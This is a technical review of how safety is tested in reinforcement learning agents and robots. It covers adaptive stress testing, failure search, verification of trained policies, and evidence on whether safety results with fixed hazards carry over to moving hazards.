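A search like this can find failures even when nothing in the environment moves. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* took agents that had matched human players' average performance at navigating mazes and optimised the structure of the maze to make them fail. The agents failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. These were task failures, not safety violations, but the average score had hidden them in the same way.

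### Adaptive stress testing

A pedestrian makes decisions throughout an episode, so a search over starting conditions doesn't cover everything that could go wrong. Adaptive stress testing searches over the whole sequence. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define a disturbance $x_t$ as anything outside the tested system that the simulator would normally decide by chance at step $t$, such as a gust of wind or another driver's acceleration. They look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

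$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulator, $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance in that state, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The probabilities matter because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the line too late for any driver to avoid it. The product ranks likely failures above unlikely ones.

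The search is a reinforcement learning problem in which the tester's program, the adversary, is the learner. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. At every step, the adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and it receives a larger penalty for less likely choices. It receives no further penalty if the episode ends in a collision. If time runs out first, the further penalty is 10,000 plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term lets the adversary learn that a near miss was a better attempt than a wide one, which it could not learn from a pass or fail result alone.

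Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator but no knowledge of how the tested system works internally. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They searched for the most likely near-collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported their findings to the development team. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which used less computation and found failures that were more likely to occur.

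*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes the method as a prominent approach in aerospace, driving and shipping. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the adversary trains on a bank of traffic situations with different ship positions, headings and speeds, so that it learns a general way of causing collisions. The tester can then use the same adversary to test several collision-avoidance systems.

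Developers of a mature system may have to search for failures deliberately. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial driving planner so reliable that random simulation could not find its failures efficiently. The paper instead used adaptive stress testing and a newer method called DiFS, which repeatedly trains on its own samples. DiFS found failures whose disturbances were about as probable as those in ordinary random runs. That comparison is loose because it scores failures only up to the collision but scores collision-free random runs over their full length.

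### How many failures random testing misses

The best recent results come from *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Like Uesato and colleagues, it uses the training log, but it keeps the record of every step instead of just the starting conditions and the outcome. A network learns from this record how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. Given a new scenario, the network predicts several possible episodes, estimates when each would end and whether it would end in failure, and averages the results into a score. An ensemble of ten such networks ranks 3,000 scenarios in about half a minute, and only the most promising are run in the real simulator.

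Each method could run 50 scenarios in the simulator. The table shows how many failures each method found that were not already in the training log, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Task | Random testing | Best other failure predictor | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car among parked cars | 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 4 at most | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving a winding track by camera | Under 1 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

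The parking task is good evidence for the fourth view because every hazard in it stands still. At half a failure per 50 runs, about 60% of random tests of that size would find no failure at all, and the developers could report a perfect score for an agent with which search finds 14 or 15 failures in the same number of runs. (A run also counts as a failure if the car doesn't park, so not all of these are collisions.)

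The margin on the driving track is harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues re-ran roads from the training log with the finished agent, it left the road on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 roads should yield about six failures. Random testing found fewer than one, which suggests that the roads it used were easier than those in the log.

The re-runs also test whether an agent's past results predict its current ones. Of about 4,500 parking scenarios, the finished agent passed 71 that the log recorded as failures and failed 20 that the log recorded as passes. The log is a useful guide to where the finished agent is weak, but a tester who only replayed the old failures would find that many no longer occur.

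In other comparisons, search does less well against random testing. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five search methods and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. In the driving simulator CARLA, random testing found 157 distinct failures and the most productive search method, MDPFuzz, found 291, although its total varied a lot between repetitions. On a simple task where only a car's starting position varied, MDPFuzz's lead was much smaller, at 5,861 to 5,731. The other four methods found fewer failures than random testing on both of the simpler tasks, largely because time spent choosing scenarios left less time to run them.

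A high failure count can also come from repeats of the same failure. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by how the car behaved, MDPFuzz's 291 fell into two groups and random testing's 157 into about six. In one version of Xu and colleagues' search on the driving track, 33 of roughly 37 failures were exact repeats of ones already in the log.

Kang and colleagues also found that the starting conditions from which different methods produced failures overlapped very little. Each method evidently misses most of what the others find, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a different method would also find none. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that methods that search for failures can't normally prove that there are none.

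A search also doesn't directly measure how often an agent fails. It picks scenarios for being dangerous, so the 14.5 failures in 50 parking runs don't mean a failure rate of 29%. Importance sampling, a standard correction, weights each failure by how often its scenario would come up naturally divided by how often the search chose it. If 15 of 50 runs failed, all in scenarios the search chose 100 times more often than they would come up naturally, the estimated failure rate is 15 × 0.01 / 50, or 0.3%. The estimate will still be too low if the search never tries some other kind of scenario in which the agent fails.

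### Keeping the adversary fair

The obvious objection is that a strong enough adversary can always force a collision, so finding one proves nothing about the agent. Researchers who build these tools take the objection seriously. Corso and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tended to settle on unavoidable failures, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, even though it penalises unlikely behaviour.

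One reply is to limit what the adversary may do. A cap on the pedestrian's acceleration rules out some impossible attacks, and the penalty on unlikely disturbances discourages improbable ones. Both depend on a judgement of how pedestrians behave, and a poor estimate of the probabilities will direct the search toward the wrong failures.

Corso and colleagues changed the adversary's scoring so that a collision counts as a success only if the car had already broken a stated set of driving rules. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions the adversary caused under the original scoring, but under the new scoring it had behaved improperly in all of them, in most cases for more than a quarter of the episode. In one collision, sensor noise led the car to keep driving when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it, which is a kind of fault engineers can address. Whether the rules assign blame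 correctly is a separate dispute about which collisions a driver could have avoided.

Another check, which needs no theory of blame, is whether a different policy or system succeeds where the tested one fails. When the tested agent fails a scenario, Kang and colleagues rerun it with a separately trained policy in control and keep the scenario only if that policy succeeds. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses several policies that behave differently, and favours scenarios that many of them fail but at least one can solve. One version of Lee and colleagues' method searches for encounters in which the new aircraft system fails and an older one does not.

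If another policy got through a scenario, the scenario was survivable. But the check also discards every scenario in which both policies fail, including those that a better policy could have survived. In CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5% of random tests. The check therefore probably undercounts avoidable failures, which is the safer error when the objection is that the test was unfair.

### Verifying a trained policy

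Verification tries to cover every scenario. The proofs built into safety filters do this by correcting a policy's actions, whereas verification of a trained policy checks whether the network is safe without correction. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start with a region of states, such as a small range of positions, speeds and angles for a drone. A program computes a box guaranteed to contain every state the drone could be in after one step, then a box for two steps, and so on up to $K$ steps. If none of the boxes touches an obstacle or an unsafe angle, the drone is safe for $K$ steps from every starting state in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated.

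Computing the exact set of reachable states is too hard, so the boxes have to be larger than that set, and the excess accumulates. If a box 10 cm wide grew by 5% at every step, it would be 16 cm wide after 10 steps and 1.15 m wide after 50. At that size it may overlap an obstacle that the drone would never hit, so verification can fail even when the policy is safe.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others on tasks that included flying a simulated drone in two dimensions past fixed obstacles. Two of the existing methods, PPO-PID and CAP, had safety scores of 99.3% to 99.5% in simulation. For both methods, the program could verify 0.0% of the starting states as safe for 50 steps.

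The drone plainly stayed safe from most starting states, so the 0.0% does not make the high scores worthless. The 0.0% could arise because the boxes grew too fast, or because unsafe starts were scattered so widely that every region contained some. But the scores give no way to tell the safe starts from the unsafe ones. A small test is also likely to miss a failure rate of 0.5% to 0.7%, since a 20-episode trial of either policy would show no failures about nine times in ten.

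Training a policy to be easy to verify narrows the gap. Wu and colleagues first train for safety over one step, then gradually extend the horizon. At each stage they penalise the policy when a computed box overlaps something unsafe, and they keep returning to regions that came close to a violation at earlier stages. If one controller can't cover every starting state, they train others for the rest. The resulting controllers had verified horizons up to ten times as long as those of existing methods. They also had no violations in simulation over whole episodes, but beyond the verified horizon the evidence comes only from sampled runs.

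In one of the five tasks, the drone flies among obstacles that move at constant speed, and the program knows their motion in advance. The verified result would cover every start in the region, but not an obstacle that slows down.

The standard objection to both verification and safety filters is that the proof holds only for the model. Wu and colleagues assume that a known neural network describes exactly how the drone moves, with no randomness, but real machines don't behave exactly like their models. In the ten pedestrian trials, the robot's safety measure should have stayed at or above zero but dipped slightly below it as people passed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* lists wheel slip, noisy estimates of the pedestrians' positions and delays between corrections among the possible causes. The robot had some protection because it was trained as if it and the pedestrians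 were each 5 cm larger in radius.

Defenders of verification can answer that the objection also applies to simulated testing. A simulator is a model too, and a clean record in one is no more valid outside it than a proof is outside its own model. Verification at least requires someone to write down the assumptions, so an engineer can check each one or add a margin for it. For example, an engineer can easily check whether every obstacle in a real warehouse keeps a constant speed. A record of 3,000 clean simulated episodes may depend on the same assumption without anyone having noticed.

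### What the search is allowed to vary

The argument about sampling is sound, but the difference between fixed and moving hazards still matters, because a search can only find failures among the scenarios its designer allows. *DreamTest* describes each parking scenario with 24 numbers, which cover the target space, the car's starting position and which other spaces are occupied. None of them can make a parked car pull out, so no amount of searching would test whether the agent would avoid one that did. A proof over the same 24 numbers wouldn't cover that case either.

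Random sampling is also less adequate when hazards move. In Corso and colleagues' crosswalk scenario, the adversary chooses six numbers for each pedestrian at every step, so a 50-step run with one pedestrian involves 300 numbers. The dangerous sequence may be a pedestrian who starts across, hesitates just as the car begins to speed up again, and then carries on. Thousands of random runs might never produce that timing, but an adversary that is penalized less for a near miss than for a wide one can work towards it gradually.

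## Do results on fixed hazards predict results on moving ones?

The most direct test would be to train a policy among fixed hazards until its violations stopped, then set the hazards moving and test the same policy again. None of the studies below does exactly that. The closest one changes how a single object moves while keeping the robot, its policy and the simulator the same.

### One robot arm and six kinds of motion

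In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), Agarwal and Vijay Raghunathan tested safety filters on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to carry out an instruction, such as placing one object on another, without disturbing a nearby object that counted as the hazard. Its policy was π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy never changed, so any difference in results came from the filters.

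Agarwal compared three of them:

- AEGIS, from 2025, fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the hazard at the start of the episode and keeps the robot's hand away from it. It doesn't update the hazard's position afterwards.
- Agarwal's own filter builds on AEGIS. It also guards the wrist and forearm, and it moves the ellipsoid by tracking the hazard in a camera image.
- OSCBF covers the arm with spheres and corrects the torques of its motors. In these tests it received updated estimates of where the hazard was.

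In the six test conditions, the hazard stayed still, circled with a radius of 25 mm, shuttled back and forth over 300 mm, or moved away by 50, 150 or 300 mm and then stopped. Whenever it moved, it followed a scripted path at 50 mm per second. Each filter ran 624 episodes per condition, from 48 starting states in each of 13 scenes. The circle didn't fit in every scene, so the circling condition used four different scenes among its 13.

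An episode counted as a collision if the hazard's displacements along the three axes, excluding its scripted motion, added up to more than 1 mm at any step. This criterion is strict, and the arm can fail it without touching the hazard, for example by pushing another object into the hazard.

Agarwal tested all the filters from the same starting states with the same random seed, which allowed episode-by-episode comparisons. Episodes in the same scene tend to have similar outcomes, so Agarwal ran the significance tests on scene averages, leaving only 13 scenes per condition.

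The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision.

| Hazard's motion | No filter | OSCBF | AEGIS | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49 | 57.85 | 22.76 | 21.15 |
| Circles, 25 mm radius | 78.85 | 59.94 | 38.14 | 33.65 |
| Moves 50 mm and stops | 72.76 | 57.69 | 42.47 | 25.32 |
| Moves 150 mm and stops | 53.04 | 41.83 | 40.22 | 24.52 |
| Moves 300 mm and stops | 45.99 | 31.73 | 29.17 | 22.44 |
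| Shuttles over 300 mm | 59.62 | 44.71 | 41.67 | 36.54 |

With a stationary hazard, AEGIS and Agarwal's filter scored less than two percentage points apart. When the hazard moved 50 mm, AEGIS's collision rate nearly doubled and the gap grew to 17 points. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the stationary results.

Agarwal's filter had the fewest collisions in all six conditions, followed by AEGIS, OSCBF and the unfiltered policy. Choosing the filter with the fewest collisions around a still hazard would therefore have given the fewest collisions for every kind of motion too, but the margin was so thin that someone might easily have chosen another filter for cost or convenience.

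The order does change if the score also counts finishing the task. Agarwal reports the share of episodes in which the arm finished its task without a collision. With a stationary hazard, AEGIS came second at 51.60%, ahead of OSCBF at 34.62%. When the hazard moved 150 mm, OSCBF reached 45.67% and AEGIS only 37.50%. The policy with no filter scored 39.58%, too close to AEGIS to separate the two with 13 scenes. An engineer who chose AEGIS over OSCBF for its 17-point lead with a stationary hazard would have picked the filter that scored 8 points lower when the hazard moved.

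### A feature that only helps when something moves

Agarwal also tested what tracking contributes on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 32 scenes with still hazards. The full system with tracking collided in 27.00% of 1,600 episodes. A version that guarded the same parts of the arm but kept its initial estimate of the hazard's position collided in 25.19%, or 29 fewer episodes. Tracking also takes processor time, so an engineer going by these results would sensibly leave it out.

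With a hazard that moved 300 mm, the frozen estimate led to collisions in 30.29% of episodes. Tracking that updated the estimate at least once a second reduced this to between 22.76% and 24.84%. Updating every two seconds gave 28.37%, and every four seconds 29.97%, which is hardly better than never updating. A static test alone would have wrongly favoured the frozen estimate, because it can show the drawbacks of tracking but not the benefit.

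The stationary test did correctly predict that another design choice would not help with moving hazards. Instead of tracking the hazard, a filter can detect it afresh at regular intervals and refit the ellipsoid each time. With a stationary hazard, this raised the collision rate by 8.81 percentage points over the frozen estimate, because the fitted shape varied from one detection to the next. When the hazard moved 300 mm, the collision rate was 30.13%, no better than with the frozen estimate. The poor result with motion was partly due to a safety rule that rejected any new fit more than 50 mm from the last one, even when the hazard had moved that far and the fit was correct.

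In a separate experiment, Agarwal tested how far a hazard can shift before a frozen estimate stops being useful. The filter reduces collisions when its estimate is in the right place, and Agarwal measured how much of that reduction remains after the hazard shifts.

| Displacement | Only the estimate is wrong | The hazard has moved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 92.0% of the benefit remains | 82.1% |
| 50 mm | 72.6% | 27.6% |

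The frozen version of the filter prevented roughly 58 collisions per 100 episodes on the static benchmark. It would prevent about 48 after the hazard moves 25 mm, and only 16 after 50 mm. Safety around this arm drops sharply when the hazard moves a few centimetres, and a test with a fixed hazard can't show where that drop occurs.

The difference between the two columns is harder to explain. The ellipsoid ends up 50 mm from the hazard in both cases, but the loss is far greater when the hazard moved rather than the ellipsoid. This may be because the unfiltered arm is less likely to hit the object in its new position, which leaves the filter fewer collisions to prevent. If so, the 27.6% makes the frozen filter look somewhat worse than it is.

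### When motion makes the test easier

The unfiltered policy collided with the stationary hazard in 83.49% of episodes. Its collision rate fell steadily as the hazard moved farther, to 72.76% at 50 mm, 53.04% at 150 mm, and 45.99% at 300 mm. The static test was the hardest of the six for a policy that ignores hazards.

This is probably because a stationary hazard stays in the way for the whole episode, whereas one that moves away is in the way only at the start. The unfiltered arm's task success rate supports this explanation, since it was 53.53% with the stationary hazard and 67.63% when the hazard moved 300 mm away.

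A test with moving hazards may not be stricter than one with fixed hazards. A developer could replace fixed hazards with ones that move away, report that collisions had almost halved, and describe the new test as more realistic. None of the six motions makes the hazard pursue the arm, and a hazard that approached it would presumably increase collisions.

As the hazard travels farther, AEGIS's estimate becomes more out of date, but the hazard is in the way less often. AEGIS's collision rate therefore rises to 42.47% at 50 mm, then falls to 29.17% at 300 mm. Dividing by the unfiltered policy's collision rate separates a filter's loss of protection from changes in how dangerous the scene is. By this measure, AEGIS prevented 73% of collisions with the stationary hazard, 42% at 50 mm, 24% at 150 mm and 37% at 300 mm, so its lower collision rate at 300 mm doesn't mean that it copes better with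 long movements. Agarwal's filter prevented 75%, 65%, 54% and 51%.

These results have several limitations. The three filters correct a pretrained policy and are not constrained reinforcement learning methods. Even the best filter collided with the stationary hazard in about a fifth of episodes, so none started from a zero-violation result. The filters also differ in more than how they treat motion. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate with 300 mm of motion fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, and the difference between OSCBF and Agarwal's filter was no longer statistically significant.

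The collision rates also depend on what counts as a collision. Only 48% of the collisions recorded under Agarwal's filter involved contact between the arm and the hazard, against 82% for the unfiltered policy. If only episodes with contact count, the average rates over the six conditions fall to 13.17% for Agarwal's filter, 23.61% for AEGIS, 31.86% for OSCBF and 53.85% with no filter, but their order doesn't change.

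The theory behind the filter doesn't support applying the static result to moving hazards, because its guarantee assumes a fixed hazard. The guarantee also assumes exact measurements and a safe action at every step. When the program can't find a safe action, it carries out the policy's original one. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental finding, not something the proof guarantees.

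### The same algorithms on Goal and Button

In constrained reinforcement learning, the largest body of evidence is the published scores on Safety-Gymnasium. Many algorithms have scores on both its Button task, which has moving hazards called gremlins, and its Goal task, which doesn't.

In the results published with the benchmark, Ji and colleagues trained the Point robot with eight constrained methods and a cost limit of 25. Four of the methods (TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, PCPO and CUP) stayed within the limit on Goal at level 1 but exceeded it by 13% to 119% on Button at level 1. Only CPPO-PID stayed within the limit on Button, and its reward there was 0.00 as a fraction of plain PPO's, so it kept its cost down without making progress on the task.

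These scores are weaker evidence than they appear that passing with still hazards doesn't predict passing with moving ones, because the task changed along with the hazards. On Button, the robot is also penalized for pressing the wrong button, and it has to touch certain objects while avoiding others that look much the same. Each algorithm also trained from scratch on each task, so the scores show whether a method that works on one task works on the other, but not whether a trained policy does.

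A larger set of scores can show how much of the difference motion could explain. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for a software library of safe reinforcement learning methods, reports scores for sixteen constrained methods with the same cost limit. It includes Goal at level 2, which has more hazards than level 1 but still no gremlins, the hazards that move. If motion were the main difficulty, Button's scores should stand out from those on both Goal tasks.

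| Robot and task | Plain PPO: reward | Plain PPO: cost | Sixteen constrained methods: mean reward | Sixteen constrained methods: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal 1 | 25.4 | 55.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 |
| Point, Goal 2 | 25.5 | 159.3 | 2.3 | 36.7 |
| Point, Button 1 | 27.0 | 152.5 | 3.0 | 28.2 |
| Car, Goal 1 | 33.4 | 58.1 | 15.6 | 28.6 |
| Car, Goal 2 | 29.9 | 194.2 | 2.3 | 32.7 |
| Car, Button 1 | 17.5 | 374.0 | 0.0 | 37.4 |

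For the Point robot, results on fixed hazards don't predict results on moving ones. Adding fixed hazards to Goal reduced the constrained methods' reward as much as switching to Button did, and raised their average cost by more. CUP is the clearest example, with a cost of 19.0 on Goal 1, 39.6 on Button 1 and 107.3 on Goal 2. A method's score with a few fixed hazards was a poor predictor even of its score with many.

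For the Car robot, Button does look harder than Goal 2, at least for plain PPO, whose cost was nearly twice as high on Button. But the constrained methods earned an average reward of zero on Button. They couldn't do the task at all, so their results are little evidence of how well they avoid moving objects while doing it.

The number of methods that pass is even less informative. With the Point robot, seven of the sixteen methods had an average cost of 25 or less on Goal 1, and seven did on Button 1, but only three passed both. Four of the seven that passed Button 1 had negative rewards. Two others stop an episode early when the agent breaks the constraint. One of these two had a cost of exactly 25.00 in every run, which suggests that its episodes ended when the cost reached the limit.

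The rank correlation between the sixteen methods' costs on the two tasks directly measures how well their order carries over. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order on both tasks, and 0 would mean no relation between the two orders.

| Tasks compared | Point | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 and Button 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Goal 1 and Goal 2 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Goal 2 and Button 1 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

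For both robots, the ranking on Goal 1 did not predict the ranking on Button 1 at all. The Car results are consistent with motion being the cause, because the ranking largely held when still hazards were added but not on Button. The Point results suggest otherwise, because the ranking did not hold between the two Goal tasks, and the ranking on the crowded static task agreed well with the one on Button.

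The data give limited support even for these comparisons. The methods aim to keep their cost below 25, not to bring it to zero, so a cost of 15 isn't a better result than a cost of 24, and some of the ordering below the limit is accidental. Costs also vary widely between runs. PPO-Lagrangian's cost for the Point robot on Goal 1 was 25.8, with a standard deviation of 35. The order of rewards carried over better than the order of costs, with a correlation of 0.56 between Goal 1 and Button 1 for the Point robot, so it seems easier to predict which methods will perform the task well than which will do it safely.

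Eight methods appear in both sets of results, and with the Point robot, the costs of six of them changed in the same direction from Goal to Button in both sets. TRPO-Lagrangian, CUP, CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS had higher costs on Button than on Goal, and PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost. The costs of RCPO and CPPO-PID went up in one set and down in the other.

### Near-zero cost on both tasks

Most of these methods only try to keep cost under 25, so they are a poor test of whether a zero-violation result on fixed hazards would hold on moving ones. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It describes an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the reward and cost of actions before taking them. The paper reports nearly zero cost across five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the agent working from camera images. Four of the tasks had only fixed hazards, and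 the fifth, Button at level 1, included moving ones.

SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on both Goal and Button, which shows that very low cost is possible with moving hazards and gives some support to fixed-hazard tests. However, it trained separately on each task. Its success on Button came after practice with gremlins, so it doesn't show that an agent trained only on Goal would have avoided them. Its cost was also not exactly zero. For the camera tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2, because the learned model predicts a small cost even in safe states and a limit of zero made the planner too cautious to learn.

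Which version of SafeDreamer did better depended on the task. One version plans its next actions afresh at each decision, while another uses its model only during training and then acts from a trained policy. The planning version earned more reward on Button, which Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute to its predicting how the scene will change. The trained policy did better on Push, where the obstacles stay still and the robot has to wedge its front into a gap in the box. The researchers suggest that this version suits static settings that need precise movements. Results on Push alone would therefore have favored the version that did less well on Button.

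They also tried a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions of how everything would move were exact. It still had trouble staying safe on Button. Exact predictions evidently aren't enough if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. This one looked only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the costs beyond that point, so a gremlin could become a problem just after those 15 steps.

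Two further experiments suggest how the average cost might change when hazards move. On a racetrack with fixed barriers and fences, SafeDreamer's average cost was 0.43 per episode. In a driving simulator with other traffic, it was 2.2, although the car reached its destination in all ten test drives. The driving simulator adds 1 to the cost for each step in which the car hits something or leaves the road, so a cost of 2.2 means an average of 2.2 such steps per episode. The increase can't be attributed to traffic alone because the two simulators differ in many other ways. The car was also tested on the same road it had trained on.

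### The same drones in still and moving clutter

Mei and colleagues tested the same drone systems among both still and moving obstacles. They flew their own system and three others: FAPP, which tracks obstacles and plans around them, and NavRL and P2M, which were trained by reinforcement learning. Two of their corridors are especially useful to compare because both contain 50 obstacles in the same space, but all 50 stay still in one and 25 move in the other. The table gives the share of 20 flights that reached the goal without a collision.

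| System | 50 still | 25 still and 25 moving | 35 moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAPP | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| NavRL | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| P2M | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Mei and colleagues' drone | 70% | 55% | 50% |

All four did worse when half the obstacles moved, but by very different amounts. FAPP fell from 14 successful flights to 4, and NavRL from 13 to 3. Drops that large are very unlikely to be chance, even with 20 flights. P2M fell from 12 to 8 and Mei and colleagues' drone from 14 to 11, and either of those drops could be chance.

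The four systems had similar success rates among still obstacles, between 60% and 70%, but their rates ranged from 15% to 55% among moving ones. The two filters on the robot arm also performed similarly in a static test and differently when something moved. P2M rose from last place to second, but that reversal is only suggestive because it depends on a lead of two flights in one corridor and four in the other.

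Speed limits may account for some of the difference. Mei and colleagues followed the settings recommended for each system, limiting NavRL to 2 m/s and FAPP to 3.5 m/s, while the other two aimed for 5 m/s. The obstacles moved at 1 to 5 m/s, so about three-quarters of them were faster than NavRL could fly. Flying slowly is a sensible precaution among still obstacles, but it can leave a drone unable to get out of the way of fast ones. A speed limit tuned on still obstacles could therefore make the drone less safe among moving ones.

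Mei and colleagues' drone had also trained among moving obstacles. A drone trained without them would probably have lost more than 15 points, but nobody tested one.

### Predictable and unpredictable motion

Results on one kind of motion may not predict results on another either. In the sprinkler field that Iceland and colleagues built, one planner succeeded every time when the sprinklers turned at steady speeds, and the planner that replaced it succeeded 76% of the time when the speeds drifted at random, with one second for each decision. A policy trained with PPO on the whole visible field succeeded in 85.3% of the same scenarios with steady speeds and 76.3% of those with drifting speeds.

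The learned policy went from 15 points behind the planner to level with it. It also made decisions far faster, in less than 3 milliseconds each, and took shorter routes, averaging 152 steps compared with 199. A developer who had tested only with steady sprinklers would reasonably have chosen the planner and then had to replace it.

This experiment had no fixed hazards, so it can't show what happens when motion is introduced. It may also understate how much an unfamiliar kind of motion hurts a policy's performance. Before the test with drifting speeds, the learned policy was trained for 80 million steps with them, on top of 120 million with steady sprinklers. Without the extra training, its performance might have fallen by much more than nine points.

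Limited vision, by comparison, made little difference. When the agents could see only nearby sprinklers, the learned policy's success fell by four points with steady speeds and by less than one with drifting speeds. Iceland and colleagues conclude that not knowing how a hazard will move matters more than not seeing all the hazards at once.

### What happens to a zero

Hardly any of these systems had a perfect record among still hazards before facing moving ones. The exceptions come from a master's thesis, *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Wilson, 2026), for which Wilson trained a simulated robot with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3. With two still obstacles, both reached the goal every time without colliding. Wilson also trained them with two moving obstacles, where they did almost as well, and then tested them in four unfamiliar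 settings without further training.

| Change from the training conditions | SAC: episodes with a collision | TD3: episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two more still obstacles | 100% | 100% |
| Larger arena | 0% | 100% |
| Obstacles in different places | 0% | 100% |
| Moving obstacles at twice the speed | 27% | 21% |

The thesis doesn't make clear which trained versions were used in these tests, so the last row can't be used to measure transfer from still hazards to moving ones. The table does show that TD3 and SAC, despite their clean records, performed very differently when the obstacles moved to new places. TD3 collided every time, as a robot would if it had memorised a path, while SAC never collided.

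The table also gives some support to static tests. Adding two still obstacles caused far more collisions than doubling the speed of the moving ones, so in these tests an unfamiliar arrangement was more dangerous than faster motion. A benchmark that randomised its layouts would have exposed TD3's weakness even if every obstacle stayed still.

A policy that Wilson later trained in stages seems to support the same argument, but it is weak evidence about crowded places. The policy collided in 1% of episodes when the moving obstacles sped up from 1.2 to 2 m/s, and in 48% when it was moved from a 50-metre arena to a 15-metre one. Seven obstacles in an arena 50 metres square have more than 350 square metres each, compared with about seven square metres per person in the crowds that Yao and colleagues used. A robot that rarely meets a moving obstacle isn't much affected by the obstacle's speed.

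Whether a policy with zero violations among fixed hazards would also have zero among moving ones depends on how motion causes failures. If motion only multiplies the rate of existing kinds of failure, the policy will still have none, because any multiple of zero is zero. If motion introduces new kinds of failure, the fixed-hazard result doesn't count them, and the violation rate among moving hazards could be almost anything.

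The robot-arm experiments favour the second possibility. AEGIS and Agarwal's filter had nearly the same collision rate with a stationary hazard, and the rates would have stayed close if movement had multiplied both by the same factor. They diverged when the hazard moved because an out-of-date estimate of its position causes collisions that can't happen with a stationary hazard. A policy that has never needed to use an obstacle's velocity could fail in a similar way. Neither experiment shows how often it would fail, and the unfiltered arm's results show that this depends on whether the hazard moves into the robot's way or out of it.

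The missing experiment would test a constrained policy that had no violations among still hazards on the same task with moving hazards, without further training. Testing agents trained with GUARD's still hazards on its ghosts, and agents trained with ghosts on still hazards, would come close, provided that their sensors registered both in the same way. Otherwise, an agent might hit the ghosts because it couldn't detect them.

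## Who is responsible when another agent causes the collision?

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment, and a robot that had never hit a fixed crate collided in 30 of 1,000 episodes once the hazards moved. Those collisions might show that the robot can't deal with moving objects, but some may have happened because a cart ran into it and it had no way to avoid the cart. The total of 30 therefore partly reflects how the scenario was set up. Excluding the unavoidable collisions requires a rule for deciding which ones the robot was responsible for.

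A test with only fixed hazards doesn't need a rule for assigning responsibility. A robot that starts at rest and clear of everything can avoid a collision by staying where it is, so any collision results from something it did. If the robot starts in motion, however, a collision may already be unavoidable. LaValle's textbook on planning, in the section *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. Braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle would need 48 metres to stop, so every policy would crash. A test designer can rule out such starts by comparing stopping distances with the distances to the obstacles. If the hazards move, the designer also has to know where they will go.

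### Collisions that no action can prevent

In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually happens whatever path the robot follows. The definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles.

Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works through the case of a robot on a straight line. If the robot travels at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop in front of a still object. If the object is approaching at a steady speed $u$, stopping is not enough. The robot has to reverse until it is backing away as fast as the object is coming. The gap closes at $v+u$ to begin with, and this closing speed falls at rate $a$, so the robot needs

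$$d=\frac{(v+u)^2}{2a}$$

A robot that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² cannot avoid hitting a still object less than 25 cm away, or an object less than 1 metre away that is approaching at 1 m/s.

The formula assumes that the robot can reverse as fast as the object approaches. Suppose instead that a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s is standing still in a corridor, and a cart comes towards it at a steady 2 m/s. If the corridor has no way out, the cart will catch the robot however far away it starts. If it starts 20 metres away, it will take almost 20 seconds to reach the retreating robot, so a 10-second test would record no violation. For this reason, Fraichard argues that a robot among moving objects must reason over an unlimited time, or at least until it reaches a safe goal.

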